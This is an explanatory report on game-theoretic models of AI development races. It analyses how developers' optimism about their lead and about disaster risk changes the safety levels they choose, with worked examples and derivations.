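# Optimistic beliefs in game-theoretic models of AI development races

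## What AI race models assume about beliefs

In an AI race, companies or governments compete to be first to build a powerful form of artificial intelligence, knowing that haste may make the result dangerous. Economists and political scientists study these rivalries with race models. A race model is a game, a mathematical description of a situation in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. The rivals can trade safety for a better chance of being first. Analysts solve the game to work out how much safety the rivals will give up and how likely a disaster then becomes.

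The predictions of an AI race model depend on what the rival developers believe. A developer that thinks it is far ahead has different incentives from one that thinks it is level with its rivals, and a developer that puts the chance of disaster at 1 percent will accept choices that it would reject at 20 percent. Modellers usually assume that developers' beliefs are right on average. Real developers may instead be optimists who regularly overestimate their lead or their margin of safety.

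### Players, choices and the cost of a disaster

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) describe a race between two states. Each state has a fixed research capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A state with capability x and safety s has a performance of x − s. Better performance raises the chance of winning without guaranteeing it. The winner then uses the technology, which works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise, a disaster strikes both states alike. A state that lowers its safety level from 0.9 to 0.6 gains 0.3 in performance but raises the chance that its victory ends in disaster from 10 to 40 percent.

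A safe win is worth 1 and a disaster 0. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity: how bad a rival's safe success is, from 0 (no loss) to 1 (as bad as disaster). A state's expected payoff is therefore

own safety × chance of winning + (1 − e) × rival's safety × chance that the rival wins.

A developer that cuts safety is more likely to win, but the win is worth less. The older model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman has the same structure, except that the best performer is certain to win.

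Other models vary the players or the decision they face. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) has three companies each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making systems more capable. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any moment while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. Danger begins once the leading firm passes the threshold. In all these games, a disaster harms winner and loser alike. A developer that speeds up improves its own odds of winning but, as Gan stresses, bears only part of the danger it adds. That is enough to make developers race even when their beliefs are perfectly correct.

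### What counts as a solution

The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one per player, in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a game small enough to solve by hand. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less weight on limiting risk. The country that reaches AGI first gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each is equally likely to come first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose c, the expected harm from a disaster.

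Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and x is one quarter. The payoffs then depend on c as follows.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Own payoff if c = 3 | Own payoff if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 5 | 7 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 1 | 3 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 3 | 5 |

When c is 3, two careful countries have no reason to change, because a country that accelerates alone gets 5 instead of 6. Two accelerating countries have no reason to change either, because a country that slows down alone gets 1 instead of 3. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, and the countries must coordinate on the better one. When c is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and get 5, though both would get 6 if they were careful. The game changes from one type to the other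 when c equals (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 2 with these numbers.

In a Nash equilibrium, each country picks its best reply to what it expects the other to do, and that expectation is correct. Crawford (2024), in *Strategic Thinking*, calls the assumption of correct expectations far stronger than the assumption that each player decides rationally.

Often a player also knows something its rivals do not, such as its own capability. Modellers then use a Bayesian equilibrium. Each player has a plan that specifies a choice for every piece of private information it might hold. The plans form an equilibrium if each player's plan gives it the best average payoff, given the other players' plans and the probabilities it assigns to what those players know.

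### Rational expectations and the common prior

Those probabilities have to come from somewhere, and two assumptions normally supply them.

Rational expectations is the assumption that players' beliefs match the true probabilities, so their errors average out to zero. Under this assumption, the economist Thomas Sargent writes in the online encyclopedia Econlib, outcomes do not differ "systematically" from what people expected. Muth (1961) introduced the idea in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* to explain how farmers and other producers forecast prices. He proposed that firms' forecasts scatter around the prediction of the correct economic theory, though they need not be perfect or identical.

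The common prior is the assumption that players start from the same probabilities and that their beliefs differ only because they have seen different information. John Harsanyi made it standard in the late 1960s while working out how to analyse games with private information. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that if two people share a prior and their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge (each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on), then their estimates must be equal.

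The race model of Emery-Xu and colleagues assumes both a common prior and rational expectations. Suppose each state's capability is drawn at random between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. Both states know this, and that shared knowledge is the common prior. A state with a capability of 60 concludes that its rival is weaker with probability 60 percent. This belief satisfies rational expectations because a state at 60 is in fact ahead in 60 out of 100 such races on average. In the other 40 the rival is stronger, but nobody with the same information could have given better odds, and the errors cancel over many races.

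Shared optimism about safety is consistent with a common prior but not with rational expectations. If both states put the chance of disaster at 5 percent when it is 15, they have a common prior, but it is false. If they instead start from different probabilities, at least one of them must be mistaken.

Modellers differ in how openly they state their assumptions about beliefs. Abraham and colleagues say they assume that the countries have the same information and perceptions of benefit and risk, and they leave "differing perceptions" to later work. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, make the danger a "known function" of how far the firms have pushed the technology. Gan closes with four limits of the model, none of which concerns what the companies believe.

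### A belief about the lead and a belief about the danger

A developer in a race needs to judge its position relative to its rivals and the chance that its technology causes a disaster, and it can get either one wrong without the other. Lead optimism means overestimating its position, and safety optimism means underestimating the chance of a disaster.

Safety optimism can lead both countries to accelerate when correct beliefs would have left a better outcome open. In the payoff table, suppose the true cost of disaster is 3 but both countries believe it is 1. The actual game has two equilibria, but they believe it is a prisoner's dilemma, so they accelerate. They expect a payoff of 5 but get 3 on average, and they miss the careful equilibrium, which is worth 6. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a similar switch between games, using different payoffs. If losing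 control of the technology is nine times as bad as victory is good, the switch happens at a disaster probability of 10 percent. Rivals who face a 15 percent probability but believe it is 7 percent therefore misjudge which game they are in.

Lead optimism can have the opposite effect on risk from optimism about danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states compete less when they learn they are far apart, and cut safety drastically to win when they learn they are close. A developer that wrongly believes it has a comfortable lead may therefore be more cautious, while one that wrongly believes the danger is small sees less need for caution. A model that treats both beliefs as "overconfidence" cannot represent this difference.

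A belief about one's own safety can also be a comparison with a rival's. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players who each decide when to deploy. A disaster causes both players the same loss D, whoever is responsible, so D cancels out when a player compares leading with following, and its size doesn't affect when the player deploys. This result holds only if players believe the technology is equally likely to be safe in either player's hands. Tan then lets each player believe its own precautions are better than its rival's. Two rivals can easily both believe this, although at most one can be right. D now gives each player an extra reason to deploy early, the opposite of the effect most people would expect. With a deployment cost of 10, a D of 100 and a winner-take-all prize, players who both put the chance of safe deployment at 80 percent deploy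 once the prize is worth 12.5. A player who gives itself 80 percent and its rival 75 percent deploys once the prize is worth 6.25.

### Bias, uncertainty, private information and appetite for risk

Developers may cut corners because they are uncertain, have different information from one another, or like taking risks, so cutting corners is not by itself evidence of optimism.

Uncertainty widens the range of outcomes that a player thinks possible without tilting it in the player's favour. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) has separate parameters for a lead and for technological uncertainty. When both players hold back, the frontrunner's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the size of its lead and σ is the uncertainty. If both equal 1, the frontrunner has a 73 percent chance of winning and the laggard has 27. Doubling the uncertainty changes this to 62 and 38, so the frontrunner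 becomes less confident and the laggard more confident. If σ stays at 1 but each player overrates its own position by one unit, the frontrunner puts its own chance at 88 percent and the laggard puts its own at 50. Both estimates are higher than before, and they add up to 138 percent.

In a single race, private information can also push the sum of the states' estimates of their own chances of leading above 100 percent, even if neither state is biased. In the game with capabilities between 0 and 100, a state at 60 and a state at 70 each have good reason to think they are probably ahead, and their estimates add up to 130 percent. States at 20 and 30 will both expect to be behind. Across all possible draws, the average estimate is exactly 50 percent, which is correct because one of the two states leads. If every state overrated its capability by 10 points, the average would be nearly 60. Disclosure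 can also reveal bias, because two unbiased states that see each other's true capabilities will agree on who leads, while a biased state may still rank itself higher.

Appetite for risk is harder to tell apart from optimism. A simple expected payoff multiplies a disaster's probability by its badness, so a developer that believes the probability is half its true value will make the same choices as one that minds the disaster half as much. Learning the true probability should change the first developer's behaviour but not the second's. Developers may also race without any appetite for risk. Tan's players are risk-neutral, meaning they value a gamble at its average payoff, and they still deploy when the average payoff from deploying is negative. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on people who chose between safe and unsafe steps over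 repeated rounds. Appetite for risk alone did not explain their unsafe choices, because early habits, reactions to the opponent and fear of falling behind also mattered.

### Why economists keep the assumption, and the objection to it

One defence of rational expectations is that it constrains the modeller, because the players' beliefs have to follow from the model itself. If a modeller could give the players any beliefs, the model could fit any behaviour and would therefore explain nothing. In *Rational Expectations*, Hoover and Young (2013) report that the economist Neil Wallace described it as an equilibrium concept "used in all of game theory" and said that economists who don't use it have to explain why.

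The other defence is that errors should not last. Muth argued that if theory predicted prices better than firms did, an insider could profit from the difference by speculating or selling forecasts until it disappeared. Sargent adds in his Econlib article that people who repeatedly forecast the same price adjust their rules to remove avoidable mistakes. The argument for the common prior is more philosophical. According to Hanson (2006), Aumann held that rational people with the same information should have the same beliefs, and others were unpersuaded. Morris (1995), who was among the unpersuaded, asked in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* why economists let people have personal tastes but not personal probabilities.

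The standard objection is that learning needs repetition. Sargent's argument is explicitly about recurrent situations, and Crawford observes that few applications of game theory have precedents as close as learning requires. In *Rational Expectations and Learning from Experience*, DeCanio (1979) complained that the literature was vague about how anyone would arrive at rational expectations, and pointed out that competition eliminates poor forecasters only under certain conditions.

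The learning defence looks weak for an AI race, though less so for beliefs about who is ahead than for beliefs about the chance of disaster. Developers can compare released products, so they get some feedback about who is ahead, even if rivals' in-house systems stay hidden for a while. They get hardly any feedback about the chance of a disaster that would end the race, because the one decisive observation comes too late to use. The number of developers also matters. Muth could treat differences between firms as negligible in the aggregate so long as their errors were not strongly correlated, which is reasonable for a market with thousands of farmers. But a race may have three developers, and a single one that misjudges the danger can cause the disaster for everybody.

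These arguments remove the main reason for assuming in advance that developers are not optimistic, though they don't show that developers are. There is also an answer to the worry that models lose discipline when players start from different probabilities. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* sets out to show that it is still false that "anything can happen" in such models. A modeller who specifies how, and by how much, the players' beliefs depart from the truth can still derive definite predictions.

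## Ways to put optimistic beliefs into a game

A modeller who drops rational expectations must specify what mistake the players make and what each player knows about the others' mistakes. Psychologists have measured several different mistakes called overconfidence. Game theorists have proposed several replacements for the usual equilibrium, some of which are unrelated to optimism.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

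*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) found that researchers were using "overconfidence" for three different errors. Overestimation means thinking one's performance or chance of success is better than it is. Overplacement means ranking oneself too high against other people. Overprecision means being too sure of an estimate, whether optimistic or pessimistic.

Lead optimism is a kind of overplacement, because a lead exists only relative to a rival. Safety optimism is a kind of overestimation, because the developer overrates the chance that its technology will work safely. When Tan's players each believe that their own precautions are better than their rival's, their optimism about safety is also overplacement. Overprecision is not optimism. Suppose the evidence only narrows the chance of disaster to between 5 and 25 percent, but a developer is sure that it is between 14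 and 16 percent. The developer's central estimate is reasonable, but it will see little point in running more tests.

The three errors change differently as a task gets harder. Moore and Healy gave 82 students 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each, some easy and some very hard. After each quiz, the students estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant, earning more for accurate estimates. On the hard quizzes, where the average score was 0.71, they overestimated their own scores by 0.79 points but placed themselves 1.36 points too low relative to the other person. On the easy quizzes, they underestimated their own scores by 0.22 points but placed themselves 0.48 points too high. Overprecision appeared at every level of difficulty. Ranges that should have contained the true score about 90 percent of the time did so only 73 percent of the time.

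Moore and Healy explain the reversal by people knowing less about others' scores than about their own. Suppose everyone expects to get five questions right and then gets one. A student with only a rough sense of how it went might guess that they got two. The student knows even less about how others did, so their guess for others stays closer to five, say three. The student has overestimated their own score by one point and ranked themselves one point below people who got the same score.

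If AI developers are like these students, a project that turns out harder than expected should make them too optimistic about safety and too pessimistic about their lead. This extrapolates a long way from a trivia quiz, but the result is another reason not to treat both beliefs as "overconfidence". It also makes it harder to call the errors a bias, because the students made almost no error of either kind on average on quizzes of medium difficulty. Their errors on hard and easy quizzes could therefore partly cancel out, as rational expectations requires. Overprecision doesn't cancel out in this way, and Moore and Healy's theory doesn't explain it.

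### One race for comparing the models

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, must each decide at the same time whether to launch a new AI system now or wait. The technology has a 75 percent chance of being safe and a 25 percent chance of being dangerous. Alder has run tests that show which it is. Birch knows that Alder ran them but doesn't know the results. This race is adapted from an example in *Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) in which a rival's absence is a sign of danger.

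Winning is worth 10, and launching costs 1. If both companies launch a safe system, each has an even chance of winning. If either launches a dangerous one, both lose 20. Birch's average payoffs are as follows.

| Birch | Alder | If the technology is safe | If it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launches | Launches | 4 | −21 |
| Launches | Waits | 9 | −21 |
| Waits | Launches | 0 | −20 |
| Waits | Waits | 0 | 0 |

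Whatever Birch does, Alder does better to launch if the technology is safe and to wait if it is dangerous. So Alder launches only when its tests find no danger.

With correct beliefs, Birch works out that if it launches, it will either share a safe race with Alder or cause a disaster alone. Launching is therefore worth 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 21 = −2.25, while waiting is worth 0. In the Bayesian equilibrium, Birch waits and nobody launches a dangerous system.

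### Agreeing to disagree

The most direct way to add optimism is to give a player a wrong belief and let its rivals know about it. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) sets out what this requires. Each player thinks its own belief is correct, knows that its biased rivals are mistaken, and understands what the others believe. Each player then makes the choice that looks best given its own belief, and the others correctly predict that choice.

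Suppose Birch is a safety optimist who puts the chance of danger at 10 percent. Birch knows that Alder's estimate is 25 percent but thinks Alder is too pessimistic. Birch expects a payoff of 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 21 = 1.5 from launching, so it launches. Its true average payoff is still −2.25, and the launch raises the chance of a disaster from zero to 25 percent. Birch will launch whenever it puts the chance of danger below 16 percent.

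Lead optimism can have the same effect here. If Birch estimates the danger correctly but believes it would beat Alder more than 80 percent of the time, it launches. Both kinds of optimism push Birch toward launching in this race because it can only launch or drop out, so it can't use an imagined lead to take more precautions.

Alder foresees this, so before it runs its tests it expects an average payoff of −2, compared with 6.75 if Birch had correct beliefs. Alder can't improve this by changing its own launch decision, but it has a strong reason to warn Birch if the tests go badly.

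Agreeing to disagree drops the assumption of a common prior, so Birch can attribute Alder's gloomier estimate to poor judgement instead of treating it as evidence. If they shared a prior, Birch would have to treat the estimate as evidence, by Aumann's theorem.

People do seem to overlook their own biases, but the evidence is mixed on how they see other people's. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris point to a survey in which experienced financial managers thought other managers were likely to be overconfident but failed to notice their own overconfidence. A field experiment with people who run internet businesses had a similar result. In a laboratory study by Ludwig and Nafziger, however, most participants believed that other people were unbiased. If Alder made that mistake, it would expect Birch to wait and would see no need for a warning.

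Models in which players agree to disagree take the bias as given. Other approaches offer possible explanations for it. Under diagnostic expectations, the bias depends on recent news, while Berk-Nash equilibrium and biased-belief equilibrium are used to explain how a wrong belief can last.

### Level-k and cognitive hierarchy

In level-k models, players make a different mistake, which is to think that their rivals reason less than they do. The k is the number of steps of reasoning. A level-0 player doesn't reason and usually picks at random. A level-1 player believes that everyone else is level-0 and makes the best reply to that. A level-2 player makes the best reply to level-1, and so on.

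A level-1 Birch believes that Alder will toss a coin to decide whether to launch, whatever Alder's tests show. Birch expects −0.375 from launching, because it might be the only one to launch a safe technology. It expects −2.5 from waiting, because it thinks Alder has a 50% chance of launching even if the technology is dangerous. So Birch launches. A level-2 Birch believes that Alder is level-1. Even a level-1 Alder launches only after clean tests, so the level-2 Birch predicts Alder correctly and waits.

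The cognitive hierarchy model changes what the higher levels believe. A level-2 player now expects a mixture of level-0 and level-1 rivals, in proportion to how common they are. The average level in the population alone determines these proportions, and Crawford reports that estimates of it are often close to 1.5. With that value, a level-2 Birch believes there is a 40 percent chance that Alder is at level 0 and decides by coin toss. Birch still waits, but only narrowly, because it expects a payoff of −1 from waiting and −1.5 from launching. Higher levels wait too. Across many races, about 45 percent of companies in Birch's position would launch: all of those at level 1 and half of those at level 0.

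These models have good experimental support in games people have not played before. Crawford describes an experiment in which 88 people played 16 different guessing games with no feedback. The games had hundreds of possible guesses, so matching a rule by luck was very unlikely. Even so, 43 people matched a single rule exactly in at least seven of the games. Twenty were level-1, twelve level-2 and three level-3, and eight played the equilibrium.

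A level-1 Birch launches because it thinks Alder is careless. It judges both the danger and its chances in a straight race with Alder correctly, so it isn't an optimist in either of the senses that matter for a race. Someone who saw only the launch could easily mistake Birch's belief about Alder for safety optimism.

### Cursed equilibrium

In a cursed equilibrium, players know how often their rivals take each action but underestimate how much those actions depend on what the rivals know. The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions. Suppose several companies bid for an oil field whose value none of them knows exactly. The highest bidder is probably the one that overestimated the value the most, and bidders pay too much when they forget this.

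*Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) models players who underestimate how much their rivals' actions depend on private information. A number χ between 0 and 1 measures this mistake. Each player believes that its rivals ignore their private information with probability χ and use it properly otherwise. The result is the ordinary Bayesian equilibrium when χ is 0, while a player with χ equal to 1 learns nothing from what its rivals do.

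A fully cursed Birch knows that Alder launches 75 percent of the time, which is correct, but treats Alder's launch and the safety of the technology as unrelated. It therefore gives a 19 percent chance to each of two impossible outcomes: a safe race in which Alder stays out, and a disaster that Alder causes on its own. Birch estimates that launching is worth −1.31 and waiting −3.75, so it launches. A partly cursed Birch launches if χ is above 0.48.

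Eyster and Rabin compared the model with data from several kinds of experiment. Except in one condition of one experiment, every value of χ between 0 and 0.6 fitted the data better than the Bayesian equilibrium. Birch's threshold falls inside that range, so the data do not show whether people in Birch's position would launch. The mistake matters only when a rival knows something that affects the player's own payoff, so cursed and ordinary equilibrium would be the same if Birch could see Alder's test results.

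A cursed player can look much like a level-1 player. *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information* (2022) describes level-1 players as fully cursed, because they believe that other players' actions don't depend on those players' private information. Cohen and Li point out that deeper reasoning removes the level-k mistake but not the cursed one. A cursed Birch can understand Alder's incentives perfectly and still fail to draw the right conclusion from them when it works out its own best choice. Cohen and Li cite a recent experiment that supports this reading, in which people bid against computer players that copied their own past behaviour. The participants had little reason to hold false beliefs about how such opponents behave, so false beliefs are a poor explanation of the curse.

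This mistake is hard to combine with equilibrium, because players need experience to learn how often their rivals launch, but experienced players tend to make the mistake less. Cohen and Li therefore drop the requirement that players know the true frequencies. They keep only the faulty inference and the assumption that everyone expects everyone else to reason in the same faulty way. In the race between Alder and Birch, this gives the same answer as full cursedness, since Alder's choice is never in doubt. Cohen and Li's version is probably better for AI races in general, because developers won't get to practise on a series of them. Experience from elsewhere may not help either. Cohen and Li mention construction managers who bid for contracts at work but fell for the winner's curse in the laboratory as badly as students did.

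### Quantal response equilibrium

Quantal response equilibrium lets players make mistakes in choosing rather than in believing. A player usually picks the better option but sometimes picks a worse one, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. In the most common version, with two options, the chance that Birch launches is

1 / (1 + exp(−λΔ)),

where Δ is the average payoff from launching minus the average payoff from waiting, and λ measures how sharply the player responds to payoffs. If λ is 0, the player tosses a coin. As λ grows, the player's choices approach the best reply. Each player takes the others' mistakes into account, and its beliefs about how often they make them are exactly right.

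Birch launches about 25 percent of the time when λ is 0.5 and about 1 percent of the time when λ is 2. In both cases it knows the true danger, how Alder behaves, and that launching is a bad idea on average.

Quantal response doesn't by itself model optimism, because noise only moves choices towards a coin toss, while optimism pushes them in a particular direction. In this race the noise produces too many launches because the right choice is to wait. If the danger were low enough for launching to be right, the same noise would make Birch wait too often.

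Goeree and Louis (2018), in *M Equilibrium*, go further and argue that quantal response equilibrium makes stranger assumptions about beliefs than Nash equilibrium does. Players in the quantal response model can't reliably pick their own best option, but they know the exact probabilities of everyone else's errors. Goeree and Louis quote a behavioural economist who liked "the Q and the R but not the E". A modeller can keep the noisy choices and add biased beliefs, as some later versions do, but the optimism then comes from the biased beliefs.

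### What people believe in laboratory games

Nash equilibrium poorly predicts how people play unfamiliar games for the first time. For *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024), Zhu, Peterson and colleagues collected more than 90,000 decisions in 2,416 two-player games. They scored each theory on a scale from 0 percent, for random guessing, to 100 percent, for a neural network trained on the data. Nash equilibrium scored 24 percent, while a model that combined level-1 reasoning, noisy choice and risk aversion scored 82 percent.

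Those scores come from choices alone, and a wrong prediction about choices could be due to wrong beliefs or to noise. To separate the two, experimenters have to ask people what they believe. Goeree and Louis did this with five versions of a game. Nash equilibrium, quantal response and level-k each predict that behaviour will be the same across the versions. But both choices and beliefs differed between versions, and the beliefs didn't match the choices.

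The broadest test of this kind is in *S Equilibrium* (Goeree and García-Pola, 2023), where 141 people played thirteen games with three options per player. In every round, players chose an option and stated how likely their opponent was to choose each one, and they could earn money for accurate beliefs. They then saw their opponent's choice and moved on to another opponent, for seven or fifteen rounds in all.

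The average belief differed from average play in all thirteen games, often by a large amount. In one game, players chose the same option 91 percent of the time, but on average they gave it a 56 percent chance. These results count against both Nash equilibrium and quantal response equilibrium, which assume correct beliefs. Level-k did no better as a theory of belief, since only 3.7 percent of the stated beliefs were ones that a level-k player would hold. Players chose the best reply to their stated beliefs only 64 percent of the time.

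Goeree and García-Pola's own proposal, S equilibrium, has a much weaker requirement for beliefs. They can be wrong as long as they lead to the same best option as correct beliefs would. About 78 percent of the stated beliefs met this requirement. Wrong beliefs are therefore common but often harmless, and the same would be true in a race. For example, Birch would still wait if it thought the danger was 20 percent instead of 25.

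These experiments give no evidence of optimism. In all thirteen games, players underestimated how often others would choose the most popular option, which looks like caution about predicting strangers. The payoffs were shown on screen, so players could not misjudge a danger, and no player had a lead to overestimate. The experiments show that correct beliefs are a poor default assumption, but they don't show in which direction AI developers' beliefs are wrong.

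### The objection that biases can fit anything

A modeller who is free to choose the players' mistakes can explain almost any behaviour. Crawford cites a proof by Haile and colleagues that quantal response equilibrium can fit some kinds of dataset perfectly if there are no limits on the pattern of errors. Goeree and García-Pola make the same point about level-k with a game in which level-1 players choose one option and level-2 players choose the other. The modeller can fit any result by assuming that the share of level-1 players equals the share of people who chose the first option. Models of optimistic beliefs have the same problem. Gui and Taşkesen (2025), in *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs*, study players who take the most favourable view of how random shocks to their payoffs move together. They find that no behaviour could refute the model if the modeller can freely choose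 which views are available to the players.

The race between Alder and Birch has the same problem. If Birch launches, it may underestimate the danger or overrate its chance of beating Alder. It may also think Alder is careless, fail to see what Alder's absence would mean, or have launched by mistake. We can't tell which from a single launch, yet the best way to prevent another depends on the cause. Convincing Birch that the danger is 25 percent would stop a safety optimist, but not a level-1 or cursed Birch, which already believes it. Explaining how Alder makes its decisions should help a level-1 Birch, but not a cursed one, which already knows.

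The best reply to the objection is to measure the bias outside the game it is supposed to explain. If Birch's past forecasts show that it estimates risk at about 40 percent of its true level, the modeller has to use that figure in the race and accept the result, so the prediction can turn out to be wrong. Gui and Taşkesen limit optimism in a similar but more theoretical way. They allow players to be optimistic only about things that the players' own data could never settle, which is enough to make their model testable again.

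Biases are also hard to measure because they may change from one task to another. Li (2024) compared people's overconfidence across baseball forecasts, reasoning puzzles and guesses of people's weight, and found that overestimation and overplacement were not stable across tasks. Overprecision may be stable, depending on how the researcher asks about it. Zhu and colleagues similarly found that noise and depth of reasoning changed with the game, and letting both vary raised their score from 82 to as much as 97 percent. A quiz given to AI executives would therefore be a poor guide to how they judge a race. Forecasts from their own work, such as what a safety test will find or when a rival will release its next system, would be better if they write them down before anyone knows the answer.

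## Optimism in a one-shot choice between speed and safety

Birch could only launch or wait, so it couldn't respond to an imagined lead by taking more care. The standard model in which developers choose how careful to be comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that became a journal article in 2016. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* credits it as the first formal model of a race to the bottom on AI safety, and Gan still builds on it.

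### The model with correct beliefs

The model works like the two-state race of Emery-Xu and colleagues and has the same payoffs, except that it has n teams and the team with the highest score, x − s, always wins. Each team's capability x is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.

The number μ determines how much a team can gain by neglecting safety. If μ is small, the teams are close in capability and a reckless one can easily overtake the others, but differences in capability usually decide the race when μ is large.

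In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues also solve versions in which teams know their own capability or everyone's. They argue that a team might not know its own capability because AI developers know what money and talent they have, but not how hard the problem is or which approach will work.

To find the equilibrium, suppose all n teams have chosen the same safety level s, so each wins with probability 1/n. One team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε.

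The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es, so the cut brings a gain of esε/μ. The cost arises when the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. In that case a disaster is now more likely by ε, so the cost is ε/n. At the equilibrium the gain equals the cost, which gives

s = μ/(en),

or full safety if this is more than 1. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of a disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. These figures are not forecasts, because they depend heavily on μ. If μ were 2, two teams would choose full safety.

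### Adding lead optimism and safety optimism

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the teams' beliefs are correct. The extension to optimistic beliefs below is this report's own calculation. It sets μ to 1 and gives all n teams the same biases. The teams agree to disagree, so each correctly predicts how much safety the others will choose but thinks that the others overrate themselves.

A team with lead optimism b believes its capability lies between b and 1 + b, though the true range is 0 to 1. It judges its rivals' range correctly. A team with safety optimism perceives only a fraction m of the true risk, no matter which team builds the AI. If the winner's safety level is s, the optimistic team puts the chance of a disaster at m(1 − s) and the chance that the AI works at q = 1 − m(1 − s).

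The team's estimate of its own chance of winning comes first. If all teams choose the same safety level, a team with capability x beats one rival with probability x and all n − 1 rivals with probability x^(n−1). A team with a capability above 1 would beat everyone. The team averages these probabilities over the range from b to 1 + b. The part of the range below 1 contributes (1 − b^n)/n and the part above 1 contributes b, so the team puts its chance of winning at

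W = b + (1 − b^n)/n.

With two teams and b = 0.1, W is 59.5 percent. Both teams believe this about themselves.

Lowering its safety by ε raises a team's score as much as an extra ε of capability would, so the range it averages over moves up by ε. The range gains a slice of width ε at the top, where the team always wins, and loses one at the bottom, where it would have won with probability b^(n−1). The team's estimated chance of winning therefore rises by ε(1 − b^(n−1)). It values winning over losing at eq, so it puts the gain from lowering its safety at eqε(1 − b^(n−1)).

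It puts the cost at mεW, because it expects to win anyway with probability W and sees only mε of the extra danger. The gain and the cost are equal when

eq(1 − b^(n−1)) = mW.

Let L stand for W divided by 1 − b^(n−1):

L = [b + (1 − b^n)/n] / (1 − b^(n−1)).

The condition then becomes q = mL/e. Since q is also equal to 1 − m + ms, the safety level is

s = L/e − (1 − m)/m,

kept between 0 and 1. Lead optimism appears only in the first term and safety optimism only in the second. With correct beliefs (b = 0 and m = 1), L is 1/n and the second term is zero, so the formula reduces to the solution of Armstrong and colleagues.

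### Why the two biases push in opposite directions

The table gives the results for two teams with an enmity of 1.

| Teams' beliefs | b | m | Safety level | Actual disaster risk | Risk the teams perceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| Lead optimism only | 0.1 | 1 | 0.66 | 34% | 34% |
| Safety optimism only | 0 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% | 60% |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.41 | 59% | 47% |

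Lead optimism makes the race safer for two reasons. A team that expects to win has more to lose from a disaster, because it thinks the AI that fails will probably be its own. It also has less to gain from haste, because it believes that in some cases it is already too far ahead for extra speed to matter. With b = 0.1, a given cut in safety seems to the team to add only 90 percent as much to its chance of winning as it would without the optimism. When b reaches about 0.27, both teams choose full safety.

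Safety optimism makes the race more dangerous. A team that sees less danger is more willing to give up safety, and it also values winning more because it thinks the AI is more likely to work. When m falls to 2/3 and there is no lead optimism, teams take no precautions at all. A disaster is then certain, though the teams put the chance at 67 percent.

The safety optimists in the table put the chance of a disaster at 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for teams with correct beliefs. Their mistaken optimism leads them to cut safety so much that even they consider the race more dangerous. A developer that publicly gives a high chance of disaster could therefore still be a safety optimist.

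The teams would react the same way if the technology really became safer. Suppose the true risk at every safety level fell by a fifth and the teams knew it. They would again choose a safety level of 0.25, and the overall risk would rise from 50 to 60 percent. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) calls this risk compensation and finds that it can weaken or even reverse the benefit of making a technology safer. In the two-team race, an imagined improvement never lowers the overall risk, and a real one lowers it only if it cuts the risk at every safety level by more than half.

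The two biases can also cancel out. If m is 0.8, lead optimism (b) of about 0.15 brings the risk back to 50 percent. Correcting only the lead optimism would then raise the risk from 50 to 75 percent. The balance depends on the number of teams. With five teams and an enmity of 1, lead optimism of 0.1 only lowers the risk from 80 to 70 percent, while an m of 0.8 is enough to make teams abandon safety altogether.

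Lower enmity can also offset safety optimism. In the two-team race with m = 0.8, reducing enmity from 1 to 2/3 brings the risk back down to 50 percent. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) study one way to reduce enmity, which is for developers to promise in advance to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. Losing then matters less, because part of the winner's profit goes to causes the loser also values. By their formula, a pledge of one third would reduce enmity to 2/3 if the teams valued the donations as much as their own profits. If they valued the donations midway between their own profits and a disaster, the pledge would have to be one half.

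### Other distributions of capability

The safety optimism term, (1 − m)/m, doesn't depend on capability, so replacing the uniform distribution doesn't change it. An m of 0.8 lowers the chosen safety level by 0.25 under any distribution, unless the level reaches zero or full safety would have been worth choosing by a wide margin. The size of the reduction depends on the way the team underestimates danger. For example, if the team believed every safety level was 0.1 higher than it is, it would choose a level 0.1 lower.

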